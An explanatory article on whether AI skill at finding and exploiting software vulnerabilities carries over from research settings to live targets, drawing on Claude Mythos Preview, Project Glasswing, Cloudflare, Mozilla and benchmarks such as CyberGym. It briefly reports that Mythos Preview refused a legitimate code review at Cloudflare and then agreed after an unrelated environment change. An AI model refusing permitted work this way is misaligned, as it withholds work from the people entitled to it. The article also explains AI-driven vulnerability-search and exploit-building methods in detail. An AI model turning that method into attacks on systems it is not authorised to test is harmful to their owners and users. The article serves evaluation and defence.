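# Does AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities carry over from research settings to real-world targets?

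## What an AI needs in order to find a vulnerability, and why the setting matters

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take control of a server. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it. After disclosure, it may receive a CVE record, an entry in the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities, which has one record per flaw (OpenSSF, *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*).

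People have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. More recently, they have also used large language models, AI systems that read and write prose and code. According to an IBM essay, the first public case of an AI finding an unknown memory flaw in widely used software came in late 2024, when Google's Big Sleep system found one in the database engine SQLite. Less than two years later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a single Anthropic model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

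Most of the well-known results come from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, running on the researchers' own machines. A bank's website, a hospital's network and a router in someone's home are different from this setting. Whether the skill carries over to such targets depends on what an AI needs in order to find a vulnerability.

### One search, step by step

Jamlabel, an invented program, prints labels for jam jars. It reads a file that contains a title and records whether the customer ticked the gift box. It has room in memory for 40 characters of text and rejects any longer title. Then, if the gift box was ticked, it puts "With love: " in front of the title and copies the whole text into the 40-character space. The programmer forgot to count the greeting's eleven characters.

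A model searching Jamlabel works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to run programs. Researchers usually call the model and its scaffold together an agent. The model reads the code, finds that Jamlabel checks the length before adding the greeting, and notes that a long gift title may not fit. This is a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet shown to be real.

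So the model builds an input, a gift label with a 45-character title, and runs the program. Jamlabel rejects it with the message "title too long". That message is feedback, information from one attempt that helps the searcher choose the next. The model returns to the code and works out that the title must be short enough to pass the check but too long to fit once the greeting is added, which means between 30 and 40 characters. It tries 38, and with the greeting the program puts 49 characters into a space for 40.

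An ordinary copy of Jamlabel may well print a normal label, because the nine extra characters may land in memory that nothing else is using. A test copy with a sanitizer halts at the first extra character. A sanitizer is a tool that stops the program and reports when memory is misused. It serves as an oracle, which is any automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded. Its report gives the model a confirmed finding, which is a candidate shown to be real by a working demonstration, by the software's owner or by an independent reviewer.

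*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from NIST, treats discovering a vulnerability and validating it as different tasks. Discovery means reporting a weakness that nobody had pointed to and that is later confirmed as real. Validation means confirming or rejecting a candidate from any source and, if it is real, producing the input or procedure that demonstrates it. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. Someone who hands the model Jamlabel's copying routine and asks whether it is safe has already done part of the discovery.

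The loop can also fail at more than one step. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists five: understanding the code, inferring what an input must satisfy, constructing the input, executing it and correcting it from feedback. Jamlabel's first attempt failed at the second step and was corrected using the error message. In the *SWE-Test* experiment, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%.

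Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, argued for letting models go round the loop well before today's systems existed. Meta's earlier CyberSecEval 2 test gave a model the source code of a small program and required one immediate answer, with no written reasoning and no chance to run anything. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the test's buffer-overflow tasks, which involve the same kind of mistake as Jamlabel's. Glazunov and Brand gave the same model space to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a scripting tool, a debugger for watching the program run and an automatic check on its answers. It scored 0.71 with one try per task and 1.00 with twenty. Under Meta's original prompt, it reached only 0.20 with twenty tries, so repetition alone explains little of the gain.

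They cautioned that such exercises always contain a flaw, and that the searcher always reaches it the same way, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

### What a research setting supplies

Four conditions made the Jamlabel search easy: readable code, a copy the model could run, an oracle, and freedom to fail. The model could crash the program a thousand times and restart it without setting off an alarm or losing any customer's labels. Typical targets outside the laboratory offer different conditions.

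| Setting | Readable code | A copy that runs | An oracle | Freedom to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on open-source code | All of it | Yes, and the searcher can pause and inspect it | A sanitizer, or a test written for the task | Resets at will, no users |
| Someone else's website | Only what the site sends to a browser | The live site, from outside | Error messages, timing, often nothing | Real users and data; needs the owner's permission |
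| Compiled product | Machine instructions without the original source | Usually, on the searcher's own computer | Crashes, though a sanitizer is harder to add | Mostly, once the searcher has a copy |
| Device | Its firmware, if the searcher can get it | The device itself, or an imitation | Weak: misused memory may cause no crash | A ruined unit costs money and time |
| Monitored network | Little beyond what each machine reveals | Only the live network | Visible progress, such as access to a new machine | Any attempt may alert the defenders |

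Observability is how much of a target's code and internal behaviour the searcher can see. Testers call their work white-box when they have the source code and black-box when they work only from the outside. IBM's author, who leads a team that imitates attackers for clients, compares the outside work to "detective work through a keyhole". His example is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a website's own server to send requests to places the outsider could not reach. The page that comes back may look entirely normal, which leaves a scanner that looks for telltale patterns with nothing to match. To confirm the flaw, a tester usually needs a signal that arrives by another route, or has to infer what the server did out of sight.

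A missing oracle is just as much of a problem on devices. Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router or an industrial controller. On simple devices it is "bare-metal", meaning it runs directly on the hardware, without the operating system that would stop a faulty program on a laptop. *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* (Muench, Stijohann and colleagues, 2018) observed that traditional testing relies on visible crashes. Bare-metal firmware is less likely to crash when its memory is corrupted, so a fuzzer can trigger a vulnerability without detecting it. *Discovery and Identification of Memory Corruption Vulnerabilities on Bare metal Embedded Devices* takes up this point from the earlier paper. One remedy is emulation, which means running the firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device. This lets the searcher add better monitoring, but someone has to build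 the emulator first.

Even in a laboratory an oracle can mislead, because it detects only what its builder designed it to detect. Glazunov and Brand found that many test programs in a harder set of memory tasks contained an easy, unintended way to crash, far from the flaw being tested. After they removed it and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Turning on every available check can produce many false reports. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzing study of 273 servers that offer tools to language models, included a trial with all 74 of its checks turned on for every tool. Reports more than doubled, and over 90% were false on the tools that only this setting flagged. Choosing checks too narrowly also caused errors. On one server, the model picked a check that worked only for programs in another language, and real flaws went undetected.

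Freedom to fail gets less attention in the literature, probably because nearly all researchers have it. The ethics statement of *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) is typical: the researchers confirmed findings only on local copies and in sandboxes (closed-off environments under their own control) and did not touch live services. They were right to do so, but this practice leaves little published evidence on live targets, where it is hardest to tell whether the skill carries over. For networks, researchers work around this with a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack exercises. A range can be reset after a failed attempt, and it has no alarms to set off unless its builders add working defenders.

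The four conditions do not correspond neatly to whether a target is "real-world". A company that scans its own production code is working on real software, and it has all four. Lbath and colleagues cite a case from October 2026 in which 94.5% of the reports on a production codebase proved true, using a model whose weights anyone can download. That result is almost no evidence of how well a model would do on a website it can see only from outside. A wholly artificial exercise can also hide its code from the searcher.

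### The arithmetic of repeated runs

An AI search for vulnerabilities usually involves more than one run. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model could consider several possible vulnerabilities in one run, but they found this very inefficient and recommended many independent runs with an automatic check on each. An example with invented numbers shows how much the check matters.

Suppose that each run finds a particular flaw with probability 0.02. It misses with probability 0.98, and 100 independent runs all miss with probability 0.98^100, about 0.13. The chance that at least one run finds the flaw is therefore

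1 - 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

A model with a 2% chance of finding a flaw on each run looks useless on one run but rather good over 100. Suppose each run also has a 30% chance of producing a false report. On average, 100 runs then yield 2 true reports and 30 false ones. An oracle suited to the flaw can discard the false reports with almost no effort. Without one, somebody must check all 32, which takes 16 working days at half a day each. In about one in eight such campaigns, none of the reports is real, and the person checking learns this only at the end.

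Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, here 2 in 32, or about 6%. Lbath and colleagues give a similar figure for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where about 5% of reports were confirmed in 2025, but they give 97% for another project, wolfSSL. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities present that the search finds. On real software it is unknown because nobody has a full list of the vulnerabilities, so Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision. To measure recall, a tester can deliberately add vulnerabilities, called seeded flaws, and check whether the search finds them, but this makes the target less natural.

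The same arithmetic shows that extra runs can make up for some poor conditions but not others. Suppose the oracle registers only half of the successful attempts, as might happen on a device that seldom crashes. The useful chance per run falls to 0.01, and the chance over 100 runs falls to about 63%. Paying for about 200 runs brings it back to 87%. If the oracle never registers that kind of flaw, extra runs only add unchecked reports. If the oracle registers every success but each run has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the search, the chance of finding the flaw before an alarm is at most about 29%, however many runs are planned.

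All of this assumes the runs are independent. Copies of one model may well share a blind spot, in which case a hundred runs can all miss a vulnerability that the formula predicts they would find.

### Three hypotheses

People hold three views on what to expect when some of the four conditions are missing, though they seldom state them this bluntly.

On the reasoning hypothesis, the skill lies mainly in the model's own reasoning and survives poor conditions. Carlini and colleagues give it some support when they write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work, and that the ability came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. IBM's essay applies the idea to websites, arguing that agents are good at reading a response, inferring what the site did to produce it and choosing the next probe. Its only evidence is an imagined attack, with no measured success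 rate, so the claim is better read as a prediction. If the hypothesis is right, hiding the source code should hurt a strong model's performance little, and results should keep improving with better models even where feedback is poor.

The tooling hypothesis holds that the skill depends on the surrounding tools and falls without them. Fort states it most plainly in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, writing that "the moat is the system, not the model". He works at AISLE, a company whose business is such a system, and he acknowledges that he showed small, cheap models code he had already isolated for them. He argues about which part of the system deserves the credit and does not test live websites. But if targeting, checking and sorting account for most of the system's success, performance should fall sharply on a live website that breaks those tools, whichever model is in use.

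The rebuilding hypothesis is that searchers can replace the missing tools, so lacking them only makes the search slower and more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had their model reconstruct approximate source code from compiled programs, then search the reconstruction alongside the original. IBM's author describes attackers who work out which software a company runs and set up a private copy to practise on. Both methods make the target easier to observe before the real search begins. However, a private copy of a common web framework does not contain the code that the company wrote for itself, and practising on it does not show how the company's defenders will react. IBM's author adds that evading detection after a break-in still benefits from a skilled human operator.

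The old CyberSecEval 2 figures count against the first two in their pure form. The tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.20 to 1.00 over twenty tries, but raised the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.19 to 0.21. So the tools helped a great deal, but only when the model was able to use them. The weaker models also did poorly partly because the instructions never mentioned that there was a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence saying so raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The test programs were small and the models have long since been overtaken, so the balance between these factors may have shifted.

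Each hypothesis may also be right about a different kind of target. Rebuilding looks most promising for a compiled product that the searcher has a copy of, and least promising for a network that people are monitoring. The cleanest test is to keep the model and the target fixed and remove one condition at a time. Otherwise, a weak result on a website could be due to the hidden code, the uninformative responses or a harder flaw.

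## Open-source code with automatic checks: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview had all four favourable conditions when it searched open-source code. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, instead giving access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. This is the best-equipped case on record, so it is the easiest baseline for judging later losses of skill.

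### How Anthropic ran the search

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put the program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems, then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside it with a short prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

The model then repeats the loop used in the Jamlabel search, with no set number of rounds, and can add debugging code or use a debugger. At the end, it either says that it found no bug or writes a report with a working demonstration of the bug and steps to reproduce it.

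Many copies of the model given the same request would keep finding the same flaws, so the researchers point each copy at a different file. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' logins may get a 5. The copies start with the highest-rated files and work down. The model therefore helps choose where to look, a task Glazunov and Brand thought test exercises left out, but it only narrows the search to a file.

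A final copy of the model checks whether each reported bug is "real and interesting". This step removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody. Anthropic then sends the most severe findings to outside professionals, who validate them before anyone tells the software's maintainers. When Carlini and colleagues write that the model found almost all its vulnerabilities without human intervention, they mean the search, not the checking, which still took a lot of human work.

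They looked for unknown flaws partly because Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on their existing tests, and partly because a model may simply remember a known flaw. When they asked it to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it did refer in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published.

### Why memory errors suit this set-up

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, like the one in Jamlabel. They give four reasons, in rough order of importance. Operating systems and browsers mostly use C and C++, which let programmers misuse memory. People have audited this code so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find, so finding them is a good test. Memory errors are also easy to verify, and the team has long experience with them.

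Ease of verification matters most for the question of transfer. Carlini and colleagues write that sanitizers perfectly separate real bugs from imagined ones, citing 112 bug reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced for the Firefox browser, all of which proved real. The researchers therefore openly chose a kind of flaw on which this check works best.

The sanitizer shows only that the program misused memory, not whether an attacker could gain anything from it. For example, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many large services. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

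Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check when they look for logic flaws, in which a program runs smoothly but breaks a rule it should enforce, such as "no entry without a password". They still report many such flaws, including ways to bypass logins, but they give no separate confirmation rate for them.

Anthropic's (2026) public list of CVE records gives a rough idea of the mix of flaws found. About two-thirds of the records concern memory errors, and the others include bypassed logins and forged security certificates. So the set-up can find flaws that cause no crash. But the list contains only findings that survived checking and disclosure, so it can't show how often the model was wrong about each kind of flaw.

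### What the runs returned

The most famous result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

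The copies worked on different files, so most of them were probably never near the flaw, and this result is not a success rate of one in a thousand. The FFmpeg campaign took several hundred runs and about $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities and, at the time of writing, had produced no false reports. The researchers picked both campaigns because the bugs were interesting, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical search finds.

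Anthropic routinely tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes important open-source software. This test has a clearer denominator, because each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic grades the worst crash on five levels of severity. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest levels, about 8.5% of the entry points, and a small number of worse ones. More than nine in ten runs produced no crash. The crash rate does not measure recall, because many of the entry points may have had no flaw to find.

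### How many findings were real

By 22 May, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate findings, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, which is the 90.6% confirmation rate in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

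That rate is far above curl's 5% in 2025. But the reviewers confirmed only 1,094 findings, or 62.4%, as both real and of high or critical severity.

The rate also covers only 28% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic extrapolates from the reviewed findings to nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in total, which assumes that the other 4,450 are just as good. Suppose instead that only half of them are real. The overall confirmation rate would then be

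(1,587 + 2,225) / 6,202 ≈ 61%.

The figure of one half is arbitrary, but it illustrates how heavily the total depends on findings that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. Anthropic also did not choose the reviewed findings at random, since it prioritises the most severe.

The definition of "real" is also generous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, including duplicates of known flaws and bugs that the maintainers will not fix. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because no attacker could normally reach it. The rate is a sensible way to measure whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but a poor way to count new and useful vulnerabilities.

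By 2 November, Anthropic's count of candidates had risen to 37,966, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This rate covers all severities. The comparable rate on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published in May was 90.8%, or 1,726 of 1,900. If none of the early verdicts changed, the firms confirmed about 96% of the newly reviewed findings. The November count also includes findings from other Claude models, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview alone. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly, without the firms' check.

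The November update also lowered several totals because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the duplicates at about 1,654 and the withdrawn findings at 419, and questions how the confirmation rate accounts for them. This objection applies less to the rate than to the totals, because two reports of the same flaw can both be correct but should add only one flaw to the total.

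VulnCheck also says that curl's maintainers reviewed 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, which leaves at most 15 (44%) that were. One project is a small sample, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard than whether the bug is real, but that stricter standard is the one that matters to the people who receive the reports.

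Severity ratings are also disputed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's November dashboard shows much closer agreement between Claude and the outside firms, who gave the same rating in 88.0% of 1,868 cases. The firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical were serious.

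That 96% is hard to reconcile with the May figures, when reviewers judged only 69% of the findings they had confirmed as real to be serious. The most likely explanation is selection. The November comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and Anthropic prioritises serious findings for disclosure, so a finding that a firm downgraded is less likely to appear there.

Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that the company withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since most of the flaws were still open to attack. As a partial remedy, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone verify later that the company had a particular document on a particular date. Carlini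 and colleagues concede that a fingerprint proves nothing about what the document contains.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, the largest count in circulation. It is also the hardest count to turn into a success rate, because it comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and CNA does not say how many candidates they rejected.

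### Mozilla's count

Mozilla has explained its figures in more detail than most partners. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. They were among the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally among bugs found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found by fuzzing and other methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for a little over 300 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

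Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had also built a new pipeline by the time Mythos Preview arrived, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. After receiving a first batch of bugs from Anthropic in February, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing systems. Engineers watched it work with Opus 4.6 and tuned it, then ran it on many temporary machines, each searching one file. They also added steps for removing duplicates, sorting reports and shipping fixes.

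Mozilla's earlier attempts give the tooling hypothesis some support. It had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risky code, but they only read the code and produced too many false reports to be useful at scale. Mozilla attributes the later improvement to scaffolds that let a model create and run test cases. The models had also improved a great deal, as Mozilla acknowledges, so we can't tell from its experience how much each contributed.

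Mozilla rates a bug "high" when the sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory misuse, which it assumes a determined attacker could exploit. The rating does not mean that anyone has built an attack. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if a page takes over the process that displays it. When the model searched for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla let it treat that process as already taken over and alter the Firefox code running there. This is a sensible starting point for a defender, but a real attacker would first need another vulnerability to take over the process.

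Some of Firefox's defences held against Mythos Preview. After human researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by one route, Mozilla changed the browser's design to close it. According to the logs, Mythos Preview later tried that route many times and failed. Mozilla's post doesn't give the number of runs or rejected candidates, so readers can't use the 271 figure to calculate the model's precision or its yield per run.

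### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve something, such as taking control of a machine. A person or a model can find a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, or exploit a flaw that somebody else found. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to get an exploit for any of them past the kernel's defences. It had more success when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine.

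Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report on two newer tests in which the model receives the vulnerability at the start. ExploitBench supplies 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs web-page scripts in Chrome. ExploitGym supplies 898 patched flaws in various programs, along with an input that triggers each one, and in its standard form the defences are off. Neither measures whether a model can find a flaw. Anthropic's own tests complete the comparison with Opus 4.6:

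| Test | Vulnerability supplied? | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, crashes on the two lowest levels | No | 150–175 on the lowest, about 100 on the next | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program | No | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147 script engine, working exploits | Yes | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitBench, attacker can run any code | Yes | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
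| ExploitGym, successes with the intended flaw | Yes | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

The gap between the models is modest in the first row and very large in the others. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a similar distinction using broader evidence. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which involve building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

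Epoch had no comparable test for finding flaws, because every suitable one was already too easy, so it turned to public records. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. These increases are weaker evidence of the new model's skill than they appear, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a much larger search will find more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them.

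Epoch adds that earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws, citing AISLE's trial of small models on preselected code and the example of curl, which several AI tools had searched before Mythos Preview. In curl, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability, and its four other reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools. Lbath and colleagues offer more general support, saying that the first agents able to find and validate real flaws without human help had appeared by October 2025.

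The curl result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because even a better tool will find little if other tools have already removed the flaws that AI can find. The OSS-Fuzz figures are more informative because each model had one run at each of the same entry points, and Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. Finding therefore probably did improve, though Epoch's question is about a fixed budget, and giving models the same number of runs doesn't give them the same budget. The claim that finding improved as much as exploiting is still very hard to defend.

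Epoch concludes that the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities lies mainly in making fewer false reports and judging severity better, though Garrity's later comparison with maintainers' ratings casts doubt on its judgement of severity. The model may make fewer false reports because it can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed one serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, after reading the code, because a standard defence seemed to block it. They learned that the defence did not apply only when the model attempted the exploit. Skill at exploiting flaws can therefore partly make up for a missing automatic check, provided that the model has a system on which to test the exploit.

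Later models seem to continue this pattern. Epoch describes Mythos 5, released in June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tests. In October, Anthropic said an unreleased model had found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and built working exploits in laboratory tests. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that nobody has independently reproduced these results.

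### Cloudflare's production code

Open-source projects are real software, but a company's own systems might be harder to find vulnerabilities in. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, including those for the systems that handle its customers' traffic. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it did this.

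The company had begun its AI-assisted searches a year earlier by giving an ordinary coding agent a repository and asking it to find vulnerabilities. This produced findings but covered the code poorly. The company estimates that one session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try. The agent follows one idea at a time, and its memory fills up before it has looked at much.

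Cloudflare's replacement has eight stages. One agent maps the repository and writes a document describing how to build the code, where outside data enters and which parts trust each other. About fifty agents then search for flaws in parallel, each looking for one kind of attack in one area, with tools to compile and run demonstrations of what they find. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and is not allowed to report new ones. Further stages send agents back to neglected areas and merge duplicates. When a flaw is in a shared library, other agents trace whether an outsider's input can reach it through the programs that use the library. If it can, the system starts new searches in those programs. A final agent writes the report.

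Cloudflare also ran other leading models in this scaffold, and they found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They tended to stop after describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview went on to combine several small bugs into a serious, working attack. This fits Epoch's distinction between finding and exploiting bugs fairly well. It also suggests that much of the success in finding bugs came from the scaffold, although Cloudflare published no rates that would show how much.

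Cloudflare's experience was messier than Anthropic's. It saw more false reports in projects written in C and C++, the languages in which Carlini and colleagues praise their near-perfect oracle. The two accounts are compatible because the sanitizer can confirm a memory error once the model has triggered it, but a model can suspect many memory errors that it never triggers. Cloudflare had also tuned its scaffold to over-report so that it would miss fewer vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also sometimes refused legitimate work. It once declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code had not changed.

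Anthropic reported in its May update that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-report rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post doesn't include the totals or the rate. Both companies have a commercial interest, and Cloudflare's post ends by recommending the kind of protection its products provide.

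The Cloudflare case shows that the skill extends to private code and to flaws that nobody planted for a test. Claude Mythos Preview found bugs in Cloudflare's private code that the company's engineers had missed, and Cloudflare says it fixed them where action was needed. Other software owners can reasonably expect similar results if they build the scaffold.

It is much weaker evidence about an outsider, because Cloudflare gave the model all four conditions. Cloudflare considers tracing outside input the most important stage, and that stage relies on an index of the code across all its repositories, which no outsider would have. An outsider does have one advantage, since a request to the live system shows directly whether an input gets through. To measure how much the index or the source code helped, Cloudflare would have had to repeat the search on the same programs without them. It had no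 reason to, because it wanted to fix as many bugs as possible.

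## How much people prepare in advance: code excerpts, hints and test programs

Anthropic's scaffold gave Claude Mythos Preview whole programs and let it choose which files to search first. In many other well-known results, people narrowed the search beforehand by telling the model which flaw to look for or giving it only the code that contained one. Those scores reflect the preparation as well as the model's skill, and anyone using the same model on an unfamiliar program has to work without that preparation.

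### Being told what the flaw is

Describing the flaw gives an AI the most help. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois tested how much a description helped GPT-4. They collected 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source web applications, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in a sandbox. Their agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and a few other tools. It exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities in at least one of five tries when given their public descriptions, but only one without them. With the descriptions, 40% of single runs succeeded.

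Without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent named the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. So the descriptions seem to have helped with the attack as well as the search, although Fang and colleagues conclude that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Web search may also have led the agent to other people's published demonstrations.

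Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and GPT-4 is long out of date. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test that lets the tester vary how much help the agent gets. It contains 1,507 past memory errors from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. To succeed, an agent must produce an input that sets off a sanitizer in the old version of the program but not in the patched one.

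| CyberGym level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus the patch and the fixed code | Well above level 1 |
| 2 | Everything in level 1, plus a crash report naming functions and line numbers | Well above level 1 |
| 1 | The old code and a short description of the flaw | 9.4% (141 of 1,507) |
| 0 | The old code | 3.5% |

Level 1 is the standard test. Its descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but Wang and colleagues removed cases whose descriptions did not roughly indicate the flaw's location and cause. One description names the faulty function in an image program and says that a section of the file must be shorter than five bytes. GPT-4.1 searched for the function's name, found a sample image, altered it and caused the crash on its second attempt. This is real work, since human experts need about five hours to reproduce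 a known vulnerability from public reports. But the typical project has almost 400,000 lines of code, and the description had already narrowed the search to one function.

Giving GPT-4.1 a description of the flaw nearly tripled its success rate. The description made less difference for the 142 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, of which it reproduced eight with a description and five without. Perhaps descriptions of older flaws also prompt the model to recall training data, but these counts are too small to settle this.

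Level 0 also understates a model's ability to find flaws. If an agent finds a flaw that the patch did not fix, its input crashes both the unpatched and patched versions and counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues checked such crashes and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. They then ran GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions. It produced 56 crashes, and they traced these by hand to 22 zero-days.

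Models could therefore find real flaws in 2025 without being told about them, but OSS-Fuzz had supplied 1,748 ready-made test programs for those projects. Each program passes an input to a particular part of the project, so the model only needs to write the input. Somebody had already worked out how to build the project and which parts were worth testing.

Scores on level 1 have since risen sharply. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the best single model at the launch in June 2025 scored 17.9%, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst, a security company, thinks the test is no longer useful. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. Top scores are also hard to compare precisely. For example, *Feyospace-v1*, a September 2026 report on training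 models for security work, runs open models in one common set-up but takes the closed models' scores from their developers.

Developers mostly publish only level 1 scores, so it is unclear whether the gap between levels 0 and 1 has narrowed. A model that reproduces 90% of the flaws it is told about might find most of them unaided, or only a few. CyberGym-E2E, a later and harder test from the Berkeley group that made CyberGym, has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw, demonstrate it and write the patch.

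### Being handed the right code

A searcher can also withhold the description of the flaw but still choose the code the model reads. Heelan (2025) did this in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* with a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He asked OpenAI's o3 model to find it by reading alone, with no tools and no way to run the code.

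Heelan wanted to select the code by a rule that an automated system could follow. He took the code that handles one command, the functions it calls up to three calls deep, and the code that manages connections, which came to about 3,300 lines. But he chose a depth of three because this particular flaw required it. He also told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws. He then repeated the test with the code for all the commands.

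| Per 100 runs of o3 | One command's code, about 3,300 lines | All commands' code, about 12,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Reported no flaw | 66 | Not given |
| False reports | 28 | Not given |

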